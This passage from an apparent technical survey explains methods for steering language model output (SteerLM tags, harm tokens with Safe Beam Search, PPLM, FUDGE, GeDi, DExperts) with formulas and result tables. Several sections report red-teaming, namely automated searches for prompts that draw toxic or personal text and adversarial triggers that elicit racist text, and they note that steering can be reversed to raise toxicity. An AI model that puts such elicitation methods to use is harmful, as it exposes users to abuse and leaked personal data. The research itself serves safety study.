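This training never checks that a reply has the scores the user asked for. *HelpSteer2* (2024) addresses this with a second version. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and further training moves its probabilities towards those that Bayes' rule gives when a scoring model supplies $p(a \mid x, y)$. The original method may also be fragile. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM moved far from its starting model and had very high perplexity, though its scoring and training data differed from the original's.

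### Whether the tags act on content or style

A tag acts on whatever its scorer measures, which in these experiments may be style, content or both. PEP 8 is close to pure style because it mostly concerns layout and naming, and programmers can usually make code comply without changing what it does. Personal information is content, and Scrubadub counts the names of people, places and organisations, so the good tag favours text with fewer of these names. Toxicity involves both style and content, as crowd workers found when they tried to reword insults. Lu and colleagues also warn that their model inherits the social biases of its toxicity scorer.

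Raising SteerLM's humour score changes the style of a reply at first, and then its content. Dong and colleagues asked the model for a good way to spend a day. With humour at 3 or below, it listed activities. At 6, it ended the list with a joke about brushing your teeth. At 9, it gave no list and replied only that the best way was to spend the day with the user. When they asked for a joke with humour at 6 or below, the model replied that it didn't know any. They present this as useful for a formal chatbot, but the reply is false, since the same model told a joke at 9.

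### Source addresses as quality tags

A web address can serve as a rough quality tag without any scorer. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* tested this with a model trained on text labeled with web addresses. When the prompt began with Wikipedia's address, the model's text was several times less toxic, as measured by Detoxify, than when the prompt had no address.

The web address used as a source tag also changed the content of the model's answers. On the same set of common-sense questions, the model got 54.7% right with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

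The last 10% of training, which left out the addresses, was essential. When prompts had no addresses, a model trained with them throughout averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training and 56.7% for the model whose addresses stopped early. Replacing each address with a random string also gave 56.7%, so a tag that groups texts from the same source seems to be enough for efficient learning. But a user who wants to steer the model with an invented address needs one that contains meaningful words.

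### Harm tags inside the text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a tag to warn of harmful text rather than to request a kind of text. They scored a 1.7-billion-parameter model's training data for harmfulness and inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random places in the harmful passages. The token filled about 5% of the positions in those passages and never appeared in safe text, so the model learned to predict it wherever a text was becoming harmful.

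Safe Beam Search uses the language model's own predictions of the harm token to steer generation. It keeps several candidate continuations and extends each by one word at a time. At every step, it computes the probability that the harm token would come next after each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most likely of the rest. The harm token never has to appear in the output, and the method needs no separate classifier because the language model supplies these probabilities.

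Maini and colleagues combined the tags with several changes to the training data. They then gave all the models safety training, followed by training on mathematics problems, which is known to weaken the effects of safety training. Finally, they measured how often the finished models complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
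| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational texts about why the behaviour is wrong | 20.0% |
| All of these, with harm tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

The tags and the search together cut the rate from 20.0% to 8.4%. When the tags appeared only in the later instruction training, after ordinary pretraining, about 30% of the requests succeeded. That model also seems to have lacked the rewritten data, so timing may not be the only cause of the difference.

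The rewriting was meant to change a text's framing but keep its facts. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and child. The printed part of the conversation omits the town and the year, and adds that the victims were hanging from trees.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) repeated the training but introduced the tags and rewritten data at the beginning, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then, each model saw only safe text. Safe Beam Search worked best when the tags were there from the start. With ordinary sampling, however, the safest models straight after pretraining were those that started at 20% or 60%. The best time to add the tags therefore depends on whether the model will be run with Safe Beam Search or ordinary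 sampling.

### Tagging or filtering

*How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, an online essay about the work of Korbak and colleagues, argues for tagging on the grounds that a model has to learn what bad text is in order to avoid it. Filtering leaves a model with no examples of bad behaviour, so its response to a prompt that calls for such behaviour is hard to predict. A model trained with tags has learned the difference, and a developer can forbid the bad tag. The developer can also monitor the tag's probability before setting it to zero, which gives a warning when a conversation is going wrong. Different tags can be forbidden in different settings. A company could use the same model for a customer-service bot that blocks sexual content and a tool for novelists that allows it.

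The experiments partly support this. Maini and colleagues' model trained only on safe text complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on everything. In Sam and colleagues' tests, the model that never saw the tags or rewritten data was the least safe right after pretraining. It also answered only 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that saw them from the start, so leaving out harmful text may have removed useful facts. But in Korbak and colleagues' tests, filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. A filtered model rarely produces toxic text unprompted, but filtering doesn't teach it to refuse a request.

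The objection to tagging is that the model still learns from the bad text, so someone can ask it to produce similar text. When Dong and colleagues raised SteerLM's toxicity setting from 0 to 9, the average toxicity of its replies to provocative prompts rose from 0.063 to 0.104. They suggest that toxic replies could be useful for villains in games, and that developers could withhold the setting from most users. Lu and colleagues propose deleting the low-reward tokens before releasing a model. They accept that this is only a partial fix. It doesn't change the other weights, which also learned from the toxic text.

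A prompt can also trigger bad text without the bad tag. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would draw unwanted text from each of their models. Over ten rounds, the prompts it found drew steadily worse text, with no sign of levelling off. On average, the tagged models still did far better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information. The worst prompt for the model with toxicity tags drew replies with an average toxicity score of 0.16, compared with 0.96 for the ordinary model. But a prompt listing five email addresses drew 0.058 items of personal information per character from the tagged model, even though the text began with the good tag. The worst prompt for the ordinary model drew 0.036.

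Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula that helps to explain this. Suppose that all text is either civil or abusive. A model without tags has to infer the kind from the words so far, so its chance of writing an insult next is

$$P(\text{civil})\,P(\text{insult} \mid \text{civil}) + P(\text{abusive})\,P(\text{insult} \mid \text{abusive})$$

Suppose the next sentence is an insult 0.1% of the time in civil text and 20% of the time in abusive text. If the opening makes the text 99% likely to be civil, the chance of an insult is about 0.3%. If an abusive opening lowers the probability of civil text to 10%, the chance of an insult rises to about 18%. Whoever writes the prompt therefore controls how likely each kind of text seems. A tag is meant to settle the kind in advance, but an ordinary tag is only another token in the same sequence as the prompt, and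 the model can learn to give later words more weight.

Castillo and colleagues therefore moved the labels out of the text. Their model, with about 3 billion parameters, has a separate network that reads only the labels. The part that generates text can use this network's output but cannot change it. Instead of "good" and "bad", the model uses 844 labels for features of meaning, which they extracted from another language model's activations. Each label marks a feature as requested or excluded. During training, they also spliced together pieces of different documents, so the preceding text did little to predict what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

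The resulting model resisted prompts designed to counter the labels much better than two instruction-trained models of similar size, Pythia and Qwen2.5. It followed the labels more strongly than Pythia followed its steering, and about as well as Qwen2.5 followed its own, which had trained on more than 20 times as much text. This resistance makes it harder for a prompt to trigger unwanted text, but anyone who can set the labels can still request it.

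## Plug-and-play steering: changing a frozen model's activations by gradient

Control codes and quality tags require training a language model on a large amount of labelled text. PPLM, which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2019, uses GPT-2 unchanged. The user adds an attribute model, which can be a list of words or a classifier with about a thousand weights per category.

Bayes' rule can score a finished text in this way, but generating one requires a separate method. PPLM adjusts GPT-2's activations before each word, which makes text with the attribute more likely from the start. The simplest method would be to have GPT-2 write texts at random and keep those that the attribute model accepts. Uber's plain-language account of PPLM, *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), points out that this could take impossibly long because so many of the texts would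 be about something else.

### How PPLM chooses each word

Each layer of a transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every word it has processed. The key helps determine how much weight later positions give to that word, and the value is the information they take from it. Programs cache the keys and values to avoid recomputing them at every step. GPT-2's later predictions depend on the earlier text only through this cache, so changing the cached numbers changes how the text continues without changing the words already written or the model's weights.

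For each new word, the procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-2 processes the text so far and computes probabilities for the next word (a forward pass).
2. The attribute model computes a score from the result, $\log p(a \mid x)$.
3. A backward pass through both models computes the gradient of the score. For every number in the cache, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly.
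4. The program shifts the cached numbers a small step in the direction that raises the score. It then repeats the scoring and shifting, for 3 to 10 rounds in all.
5. GPT-2 makes another forward pass with the shifted cache, which gives new probabilities.
6. The program draws the next word from the ten most probable candidates. The shifted cache carries over to the following word.

Write $H$ for the cache, $D$ for the total shift, which starts at zero, and $g$ for the gradient of the score. With the symbol $\nabla$ for "gradient of", each step computes

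$$g = \nabla_D \log p(a \mid H + D)$$

and then replaces the old shift with a new one:

$$D_{\text{new}} = D + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The denominator is the gradient's length raised to the power $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, as in the sentiment experiments, the gradient determines only the direction of each step, and the length is always $\alpha$. The user can adjust $\alpha$ to control the strength of the steering, and setting it to zero gives ordinary GPT-2. Dathathri and colleagues took three steps of size 0.01 per word for most topics and ten steps of size 0.03 for sentiment.

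They describe these steps as "gradual reinterpretations of the past", which is almost literally true. After steering, a prompt such as "The chicken" has the same two words, but the model takes different information from them.

### Word lists and small classifiers

The simplest attribute model is a list of words on a topic. Dathathri and colleagues made lists for science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion. The science list, for example, includes "atom", "gravity" and "laboratory". The score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words $w_i$ as the next word:

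$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_i p_{t+1}(w_i)$$

If the listed words have a combined probability of 2%, the score is −3.9, and if steering raises this to 10%, the score is −2.3. The method needs no training. But the formula measures whether the next word is on the list, not whether the text is about the topic, so a good sentence about gravity scores badly wherever the next word should be "the".

The method also produces related words that are not on the list. In a science sample that begins "The issue focused", the words "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws". Shifting the activations seems to move the text towards the subject as a whole, which raising only the probabilities of the listed words would not do.

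Sentiment is hard to capture in a word list, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier for it. The classifier averages GPT-2's final activations over the words of a text and multiplies the average by a separate set of 1,025 weights for each of five classes, from very negative to very positive. They trained it on sentences from film reviews.

The classifier has to score the text together with the next word, which the model hasn't chosen yet. A gradient can't pass through the choice of a single word, so PPLM gives the model a blend of all the candidate words, weighted by their probabilities, and scores the text as if this blend came next. The score covers only one word ahead, so it doesn't reflect how the rest of the sentence will go.

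### Keeping the text fluent

Raising the score without any constraint ruins the text. Uber's example of text steered only for positivity is "great great great great great". PPLM has two safeguards against this, both of which use the original model's probabilities.

One safeguard acts on the cache by penalizing, at each step, the KL divergence between the steered and original next-word probabilities. This discourages shifts that change the predictions drastically. Dathathri and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.01.

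The other safeguard, geometric-mean fusion, acts on the probabilities just before the program draws a word. With $p$ for the original probabilities and $\tilde p$ for the steered ones, the program draws from

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, \tilde p^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\, p^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

where $\beta$ rescales the results to add up to one. Dathathri and colleagues found that values of $\gamma_{gm}$ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Here is an invented example with three possible words after "The kettle" and a weight of 0.9:

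| Next word | Original | Steered | Product before rescaling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| broke | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2^0.9 × 0.6^0.1 = 0.223 | 0.24 |
| works | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3^0.9 × 0.3^0.1 = 0.300 | 0.32 |
| delights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 = 0.426 | 0.45 |

The result is much closer to the steered probabilities than to the original ones. With a weight of 0.5, "broke" would still be the most likely word, at 40%. At 0.9, a word with a one-in-a-million probability under the original model keeps a quarter of its steered probability before rescaling, so this safeguard makes strange words less likely but doesn't exclude them.

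The safeguards don't cope with very large steps. Dathathri and colleagues continued the prompt "The potato" with the science list at nine step sizes and printed one sample of each:

| Step size | Continuation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0001 to 0.005 | An ordinary description of the potato as a plant and food |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Researchers, genes, cells and molecular structure |
| 0.05 | One normal sentence, then "experiment" over and over |
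| 0.1 | "experiment" over and over, almost from the start |

In these samples, the largest useful step size is only about four times the smallest. The collapse is consistent with the formula, which gives a listed word the same reward the tenth time it appears as the first.

Dathathri and colleagues made several adjustments to reduce the problem. For word lists, they shifted only the cached numbers for the last five words. They also divided by the largest gradient so far instead of the current one, to make the steps smaller wherever a listed word would be out of place. In their examples, stopping the steering after 20 words prevented the repetition, and the text stayed on the subject of experiments and nutrients.

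### Steering and reranking compared

The attribute model can also rank finished texts. PPLM generates ten candidate texts, discards the most repetitive, and keeps those with the highest scores. To separate the effects of steering and reranking, Dathathri and colleagues tested the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 in four setups. They generated 420 texts per setup for topics and 90 for sentiment. Three people judged each pair of texts for the attribute, and raters scored fluency from 1 to 5.

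| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The paper's discussion swaps the topic figures for plain and reranked GPT-2, but the breakdown by topic agrees with the order given here.

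For topics, steering produced nearly all of the improvement. Reranking can only choose from what GPT-2 writes, and little of that was about topics such as religion or the law. Even with both methods, the results varied widely by topic, from 27.2% for the military to 69.4% for politics.

For sentiment, reranking alone did as well on average as steering alone and produced much better prose. Steering alone raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 41.5%, but barely changed the share of negative ones, from 34.8% to 37.8%. Reranking alone raised the negative share to 54.8%, because plain GPT-2 already wrote many negative texts to select from. Combining the two methods worked well for both positive and negative sentiment, presumably because steering produced more texts with the right tone and reranking removed the failures.

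Steering for sentiment lowered the human fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79, but perplexity stayed at about 42. A researcher who relied on perplexity alone would have concluded that steering did not harm fluency.

Dathathri and colleagues also tested clickbait, the attribute closest to pure style in their experiments. Raters recognised it in 36.3% of plain texts, 33.3% of texts with steering only, 48.9% with reranking only and 60.7% with both, so steering alone didn't help. Fluency again fell, from 3.46 to 2.85.

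In separate comparisons, PPLM did about as well as CTRL, scoring 56.0% to CTRL's 50.0% on topic and 70.0% to 76.7% on sentiment. CTRL had no code for two of the seven topics, the military and space, whereas PPLM needed only a word list for each. PPLM also outscored a method that reweights the next-word probabilities directly, 47.8% to 35.7% on topic.

### How the content moves with the tone

PPLM's published samples include several prompts that GPT-2 continued without steering and with steering towards each sentiment. For the first two prompts below, all three continuations used the same random seed, so the differences between them come from the steering.

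| Prompt | No steering | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chicken | The chicken is on the grill, and a city has released an image of a planned development | The chicken was moist and fresh, with an excellent sauce | The chickenpox epidemic may be over, but a terrible flu season is coming |
| The country | A new chief minister belongs to a group of conservative politicians | The country's largest indoor painting event is open to visitors | A prison system makes prisoners use a rubbish dump as a toilet |
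| The potato | Potatoes and cauliflower are in season | A family potato chip recipe that the children love | Potatoes can make people fat or even kill them |

In the negative chicken text, the model added "pox" to the last word of the prompt, which changed the subject from food to an infectious disease, and the rest of the article followed from that. Steering the same prompt towards politics also produced chickenpox, in a passage about the federal government's role in medicine. The attribute model scores only sentiment or topic, so changing the subject can raise the score just as changing the wording can, and often more easily.

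The fluency safeguards don't prevent this either, because they keep the text close to what GPT-2 might plausibly write, and an article about flu is plausible. As in the Bayes' rule example with the kettle, no term in the objective represents content that has to stay the same.

The prompt constrains the continuation very little, even when it states a fact that conflicts with the requested tone. Dathathri and colleagues used two or three times the usual step size to continue "My dog died" in a positive tone. The text gave the dog's age as 92, called him a legend in Virginia, and expressed thanks for him. After "The food is awful", positive steering produced praise for a rock musical. The model could not delete the bad news in the prompt, and went on to write about something else.

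Steering also leads to invented facts. The potato text steered with the science list at step size 0.01 includes a made-up finding by Johns Hopkins University researchers that potatoes are more toxic when grown on genetically engineered wheat and corn. The chicken prompt with the religion list produced the claim that "chickens" is Hebrew for "the Lord God Almighty". GPT-2 also makes up facts without steering, but the attribute determines what kind.

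Users can add several attribute scores together, which makes the tension more obvious. One sample combines the lists for winter, politics and kitchens with the positive classifier, and every attribute is present but no single subject connects them. It begins with Vladimir Putin signing a law on state oil companies, and the next sentence recommends this as a way to keep food safe at home. The rest is about frozen food.

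Dathathri and colleagues fixed part of the content in advance by writing a story skeleton of set phrases, from "Once upon a time" through "But, one day" to "And, ever since then", and having PPLM fill the gaps. The skeleton sets the order in which a problem arises and gets resolved. Everything else varied with the attribute. The unsteered story is about a bank employee who collects cash, while the one steered with the space word list is about a girl in danger on Mars.

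These are selected samples, and the raters judged attributes and fluency, not whether a steered text kept the content of the unsteered one. The experiments therefore don't show how often steering changes the subject.

### Steering away from toxic text

To make text less toxic, PPLM shifts the model's activations in the direction that lowers a toxicity classifier's score. Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on online comments and compared GPT-2's output before and after steering. Four volunteers labelled 50 continuations of each prompt as toxic or not.

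| Prompt | Toxic before | Toxic after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Asians" | 10% | 6% |
| "Jews" | 12% | 4% |
| "Blacks" | 8% | 10% |
| Ten adversarial triggers | 63.6% | 4.6% |

The triggers are strings of words that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Steering lowered the number of toxic continuations from 318 out of 500 to 23. The ordinary prompts give much weaker evidence. For one of them, the number of toxic texts rose from four to five, and none of the three changes was statistically significant. So few texts were toxic without steering that 50 samples per prompt were too few to show whether it helped.

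Dathathri and colleagues chose not to publish any of these texts because they might offend readers. They report only the share of texts that were toxic, so we can't tell whether the steered model discussed the same groups politely or wrote about something else. They also acknowledge that reversing the direction of the steps would make the text more toxic.

### The 2022 re-examination

PPLM became popular, with more than 200 citations in about two years, partly because anyone could download the code and write a word list. ICLR, the conference that published it, later ran a Blog Track of posts re-examining earlier papers. One of these, *PPLM Revisited* (2022), tested how much users could control the text.

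The bloggers started with a published example, the potato prompt with the military list. Two of the three original texts contained military words, though they made little sense. When the bloggers ran the same code with the same settings, only one of three texts contained military words, and its context was closer to cooking. They then increased the step size and the KL penalty, as originally advised. This time all three texts contained military words, but with no real connection to potatoes.

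They then tried 400 random combinations of four settings, each with 31 pairs of prompts and word lists. Combinations that lowered perplexity also tended to make the text more repetitive, so none was best on both measures. This is partly a weakness of perplexity, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

In most of their tests, the prompt controlled the subject better than the word list did:

| Aim | With a word list | With a suitable prompt |
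| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | A list of question words and no prompt gave no questions at all | The prompt "What", with only a question mark on the list, gave good questions, though some lacked the mark |
| Text about machine learning | A list of 50 technical terms and no prompt gave vaguely technical text | A sentence about training a model on a dataset gave relevant text with no list |
| Questions about machine learning | The technical list with the prompt "How" gave general questions | The same list after the dataset sentence and "How" gave relevant questions |

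One cause is that common words dominate the list. The machine-learning texts drifted towards "feature" and "dataset", which are the most common of the 50 terms. To check this, the bloggers made a list of "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the resulting text was about sport.

The gradient of the word-list score explains the result:

$$\nabla \log \sum_i p(w_i) = \sum_i \frac{p(w_i)}{\sum_j p(w_j)}\, \nabla \log p(w_i)$$

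Each word influences the change in activations in proportion to its share of the list's total probability. Suppose that "sport" has a probability of 1% as the next word, and that "instance", "representation" and "classify" have 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.02%. Then "sport" has 91% of the influence, and the other three words share the remaining 9%. Steering towards "sport" also makes it more probable, which increases its share further.

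The bloggers addressed this by multiplying each word's probability by a weight $v_i$, giving a score of $\log \sum_i v_i\, p(w_i)$. In the invented example, weights of 1, 20, 33 and 50 would give each word about a quarter of the pull. Their own weighted runs moved the text from sport towards technical subjects. They present this as a first attempt, and the user must still choose the words and weights carefully.

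Their last experiment is the most relevant to separating content from style. They tried to make the text simpler without changing its subject, by using a word list of the 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 most common English words. They ran 25 prompts, from "The pizza" to "Convex optimization is", and applied four standard readability formulas. The results for the shortest list were typical:

| Measure | No steering | Steering to the 1,000 commonest words | Direction |
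| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words from the list | 61% | 79% | |
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 69.0 | 70.8 | Easier |
| Coleman–Liau (lower is easier) | 7.6 | 6.1 | Easier |
| Gunning Fog (lower is easier) | 10.6 | 11.7 | Harder |
| Automated Readability Index (lower is easier) | 9.8 | 10.3 | Harder |

Steering clearly changed the vocabulary, but it didn't make the text consistently easier to read. All four readability formulas combine word difficulty with sentence length, so a likely explanation is that the words became shorter and the sentences longer. A word list has no influence on sentence form. For technical prompts such as "A pulmonary edema is", the steered text had far fewer technical terms, which may have made it simpler but may also have removed some information.

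With a large step size, GPT-2 started its sentences without capital letters because the method's word list had only lower-case words. Adding capitalised forms would have risked capitals in the middle of sentences.

### Dialogue, and the cost of gradients

A chatbot's reply has to fit what the other person just said, so a conversation fixes more of the content than a prompt like "The chicken" does. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. They steered its replies towards six attributes: positive, negative, question, sport, business, and science and technology. They trained the attribute classifiers on reviews, news articles and single sentences, so they didn't have to collect conversations for each attribute.

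PPLM worked, but it was far too slow for a chatbot. On one GPU, it took 148.5 seconds per token, or about 50 minutes for a 20-token reply. Each token needed several forward and backward passes, and PPLM also generated ten candidate replies to choose from.

Madotto and colleagues therefore ran PPLM in advance and used its replies as training data. For each attribute, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights inserted after every layer of the frozen model. With $o$ for the layer's activations, an adapter computes

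$$\mathrm{Adapter}(o) = o + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(o)\, W^E\big)\, W^D$$

Layer normalization (LN) rescales the activations, $W^E$ reduces them to fewer numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and $W^D$ expands the result back to the activations' original size. The adapter then adds this result to the original activations. Each adapter adds less than 1.5% to the model's parameters. Generation took 0.123 seconds per token, about 1,200 times faster than with PPLM, because a trained adapter needs no gradients.

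The adapters' replies also matched the requested attributes more often than the PPLM replies they were trained on. The figures below are the shares of replies that separate classifiers assigned to the requested attribute.

| Attribute | PPLM | Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 75% | 93% |
| Negative | 52% | 73% |
| Business | 47% | 69% |
| Science and technology | 93% | 99% |
| Sport | 59% | 83% |

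People who compared the replies agreed with this order, and found no significant difference between the methods in how human they sounded. But the adapters' replies were less varied. Madotto and colleagues read 200 of them and found that they kept repeating a few words, such as "horrible" and "terrible" in negative replies. This repetition may account for some of the higher scores, because a classifier can easily recognise such obvious words.

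Some attributes were harder to control than others. Business scored lowest, and Madotto and colleagues suggest this is because its typical words, such as "car" and "store", are also common in other subjects. Negative replies were harder to produce than positive ones, perhaps because DialoGPT's developers had removed offensive conversations from its training data. The adapters gave natural replies to open-ended remarks, but when the context allowed few sensible replies, the steered reply could seem abrupt or out of place.

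In one conversation, a person mentions putting up a Christmas tree and coloured LED lights. PPLM's negative reply is that LEDs always seem to fail, while the adapter's is that this sounds extremely boring. Only the adapter's reply could be called a change of tone, because PPLM's adds a factual claim about the lights. A user who wanted a grumpy chatbot would probably accept either.

Adapters are less flexible than PPLM. The language model stays frozen, but each new attribute requires its own set of generated replies and round of training, whereas a PPLM user can write a new word list and try it immediately.

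Heavy computation has continued to limit PPLM itself. Hugging Face let the public try PPLM on its website *Write With Transformer*, but switched that version off because it was expensive to run, according to a notice on the site. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) timed PPLM at 37 seconds per text for sentiment control, compared with about 2 seconds for instructing a model some 200 times larger.

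In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) change the same cached keys and values with less computation. They compute a shift in advance from pairs of example prompts and add it once, before the model writes its first word. This needs no gradients and adds almost nothing to the running time, though they tested it on how models reason through problems, not on sentiment or topic.

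## Other ways to steer a frozen model: reweighting words, sampling whole texts, adding vectors

Reweighting methods avoid PPLM's slow gradient steps by changing only the probabilities of the next word, after the model has computed them. Steering vectors shift the activations, as PPLM does, but by a fixed amount that a developer computes in advance. Energy-based methods keep the gradients and apply them to a whole draft at once, so the end of a text can affect its beginning.

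### Reweighting the next word

Reweighting applies Bayes' rule one word at a time, multiplying the frozen model's probability for each candidate by the attribute model's score. Here is an invented example for a model completing "The soup was":

| Next word | Model's probability | Positivity score | After multiplying | With the score cubed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delicious | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
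| fine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| awful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

For "delicious", the product is 0.18, and dividing by the total of 0.46 gives 0.39. Cubing the scores, a common way to steer harder, reduces "awful" from three times in ten to about once in 700 and makes "delicious" the most likely word. The three words express different opinions of the soup, so the steering has changed the content of the text as well as its tone. A word like "disappointing" would soften the tone and keep the opinion, but the formula would still favour "delicious" because it has a higher score.

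*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from unfinished text whether the complete text will have a given attribute, such as formality. It cuts each training text off after every word and gives each fragment the label of the complete text, so a formal letter of 50 words provides 50 training examples.

For topics, Yang and Klein's classifier predicts whether a given word will appear later in the text. With a list of $N$ topic words $w_j$, the program adds this amount to the log-probability of each candidate:

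$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(w_j \mid x_{1:i})$$

FUDGE sets $\lambda$ to 4, which approximates requiring four randomly chosen words from the list to all appear. One sample about space describes "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list, but it made "Earth", which was on the list, more likely to follow. In a direct comparison, people judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE's slightly more fluent. FUDGE generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

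Predicting what comes later in a text also helps control its form. Yang and Klein used FUDGE to write a second line for the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first. The new line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They trained a classifier for each requirement and added the log-probabilities. FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a model trained for the task and 0% for PPLM. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", it wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

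Yang and Klein also tested FUDGE on a task where the content was fixed, unlike the couplets, which could be about anything. They translated transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into English and steered the English towards formality. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations, and used a separate classifier to score formality from 0 to 1.

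| Method | BLEU | Formality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation model alone | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| Translation model steered by FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| Translation, then rewriting by a style model | 7.87 | 0.96 |

The style model made nearly everything formal and lost much of the meaning. FUDGE kept the meaning because the translation model's probabilities depend on the Spanish, so a formal word with the wrong meaning starts with a low probability. But it changed the style only slightly. Many of its edits were to capital letters and punctuation, though in one sentence it also removed a false start. The BLEU scores may be slightly too favorable to FUDGE, since the reference translations were tidied versions of the speech. Yang and Klein chose not to increase the steering strength because this departs from Bayes' rule, so the experiment doesn't show how formal the translations could become without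 losing meaning.

### Comparing two control codes

An ordinary classifier has to run separately for each candidate word, which is why FUDGE scores only the 200 most likely ones. Krause and colleagues found a cheaper way to score the whole vocabulary. Their method, GeDi, uses a small language model trained with two opposite control codes, such as positive ($c$) and negative ($\bar c$). If the codes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text belongs to the first:

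$$p(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{p(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{p(x_{1:t} \mid c) + p(x_{1:t} \mid \bar c)}$$

GeDi scores every possible next word with two passes through the small model, one under each code. It raises the scores to a power above one and removes low-scoring words, so it steers more strongly than Bayes' rule would. The largest GPT-2 model took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

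Comparing the codes also cancels what they have in common. Suppose a small model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a probability of 3% under both codes, and "delightful" 0.9% under the positive code and 0.1% under the negative one. If the text so far is neutral, "cinematic" scores 0.5 and "delightful" 0.9. "Cinematic" gets no advantage, although the small model would often generate it on its own.

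In Krause and colleagues' test on book openings, the film-review model did much better scoring GPT-2's candidate words than writing the continuations itself. Tone is again rated from 1 to 5.

| Method | Tone, positive code | Tone, negative code | Resembles a film review (positive, negative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model writes the text | 3.13 | 2.50 | 55%, 63% |
| Small model steers GPT-2 | 3.85 | 1.85 | 2%, 16% |
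| PPLM steers GPT-2 | 3.53 | 2.62 | 3%, 2% |

The tone became stronger and most of the unwanted genre disappeared. This separates style from content better, because the positive code no longer also means "film review". But the comparison removes only what the two codes share, so if positive reviews describe different events from negative ones, those events still affect the score.

GeDi can also steer by topic. Krause and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a topic word matched a news text, using only the topics "world", "sports", "business" and "science". Given only a topic word it had not been trained on, such as "climate" or "education", the model could steer text generated from short, neutral prompts towards that topic. This worked less well with longer prompts.

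### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, do without the classifier and compare two language models directly. They train an expert on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text with the opposite one. With $P^+$ and $P^-$ for their next-word probabilities, the program draws from

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

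A word keeps its original weight if the expert and anti-expert give it the same probability. If the expert gives "delicious" 10% and the anti-expert gives it 2%, the ratio is 5, and with $\alpha$ at 1 the word's weight rises fivefold. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3.2 for sentiment, which would multiply the weight by about 172. To keep the text fluent, they first remove words that are unlikely under the frozen model, so even a large ratio can't bring back a word that makes no sense in context.

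The evaluation used 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each, but only 1,000 of those prompts for PPLM because it was so slow.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

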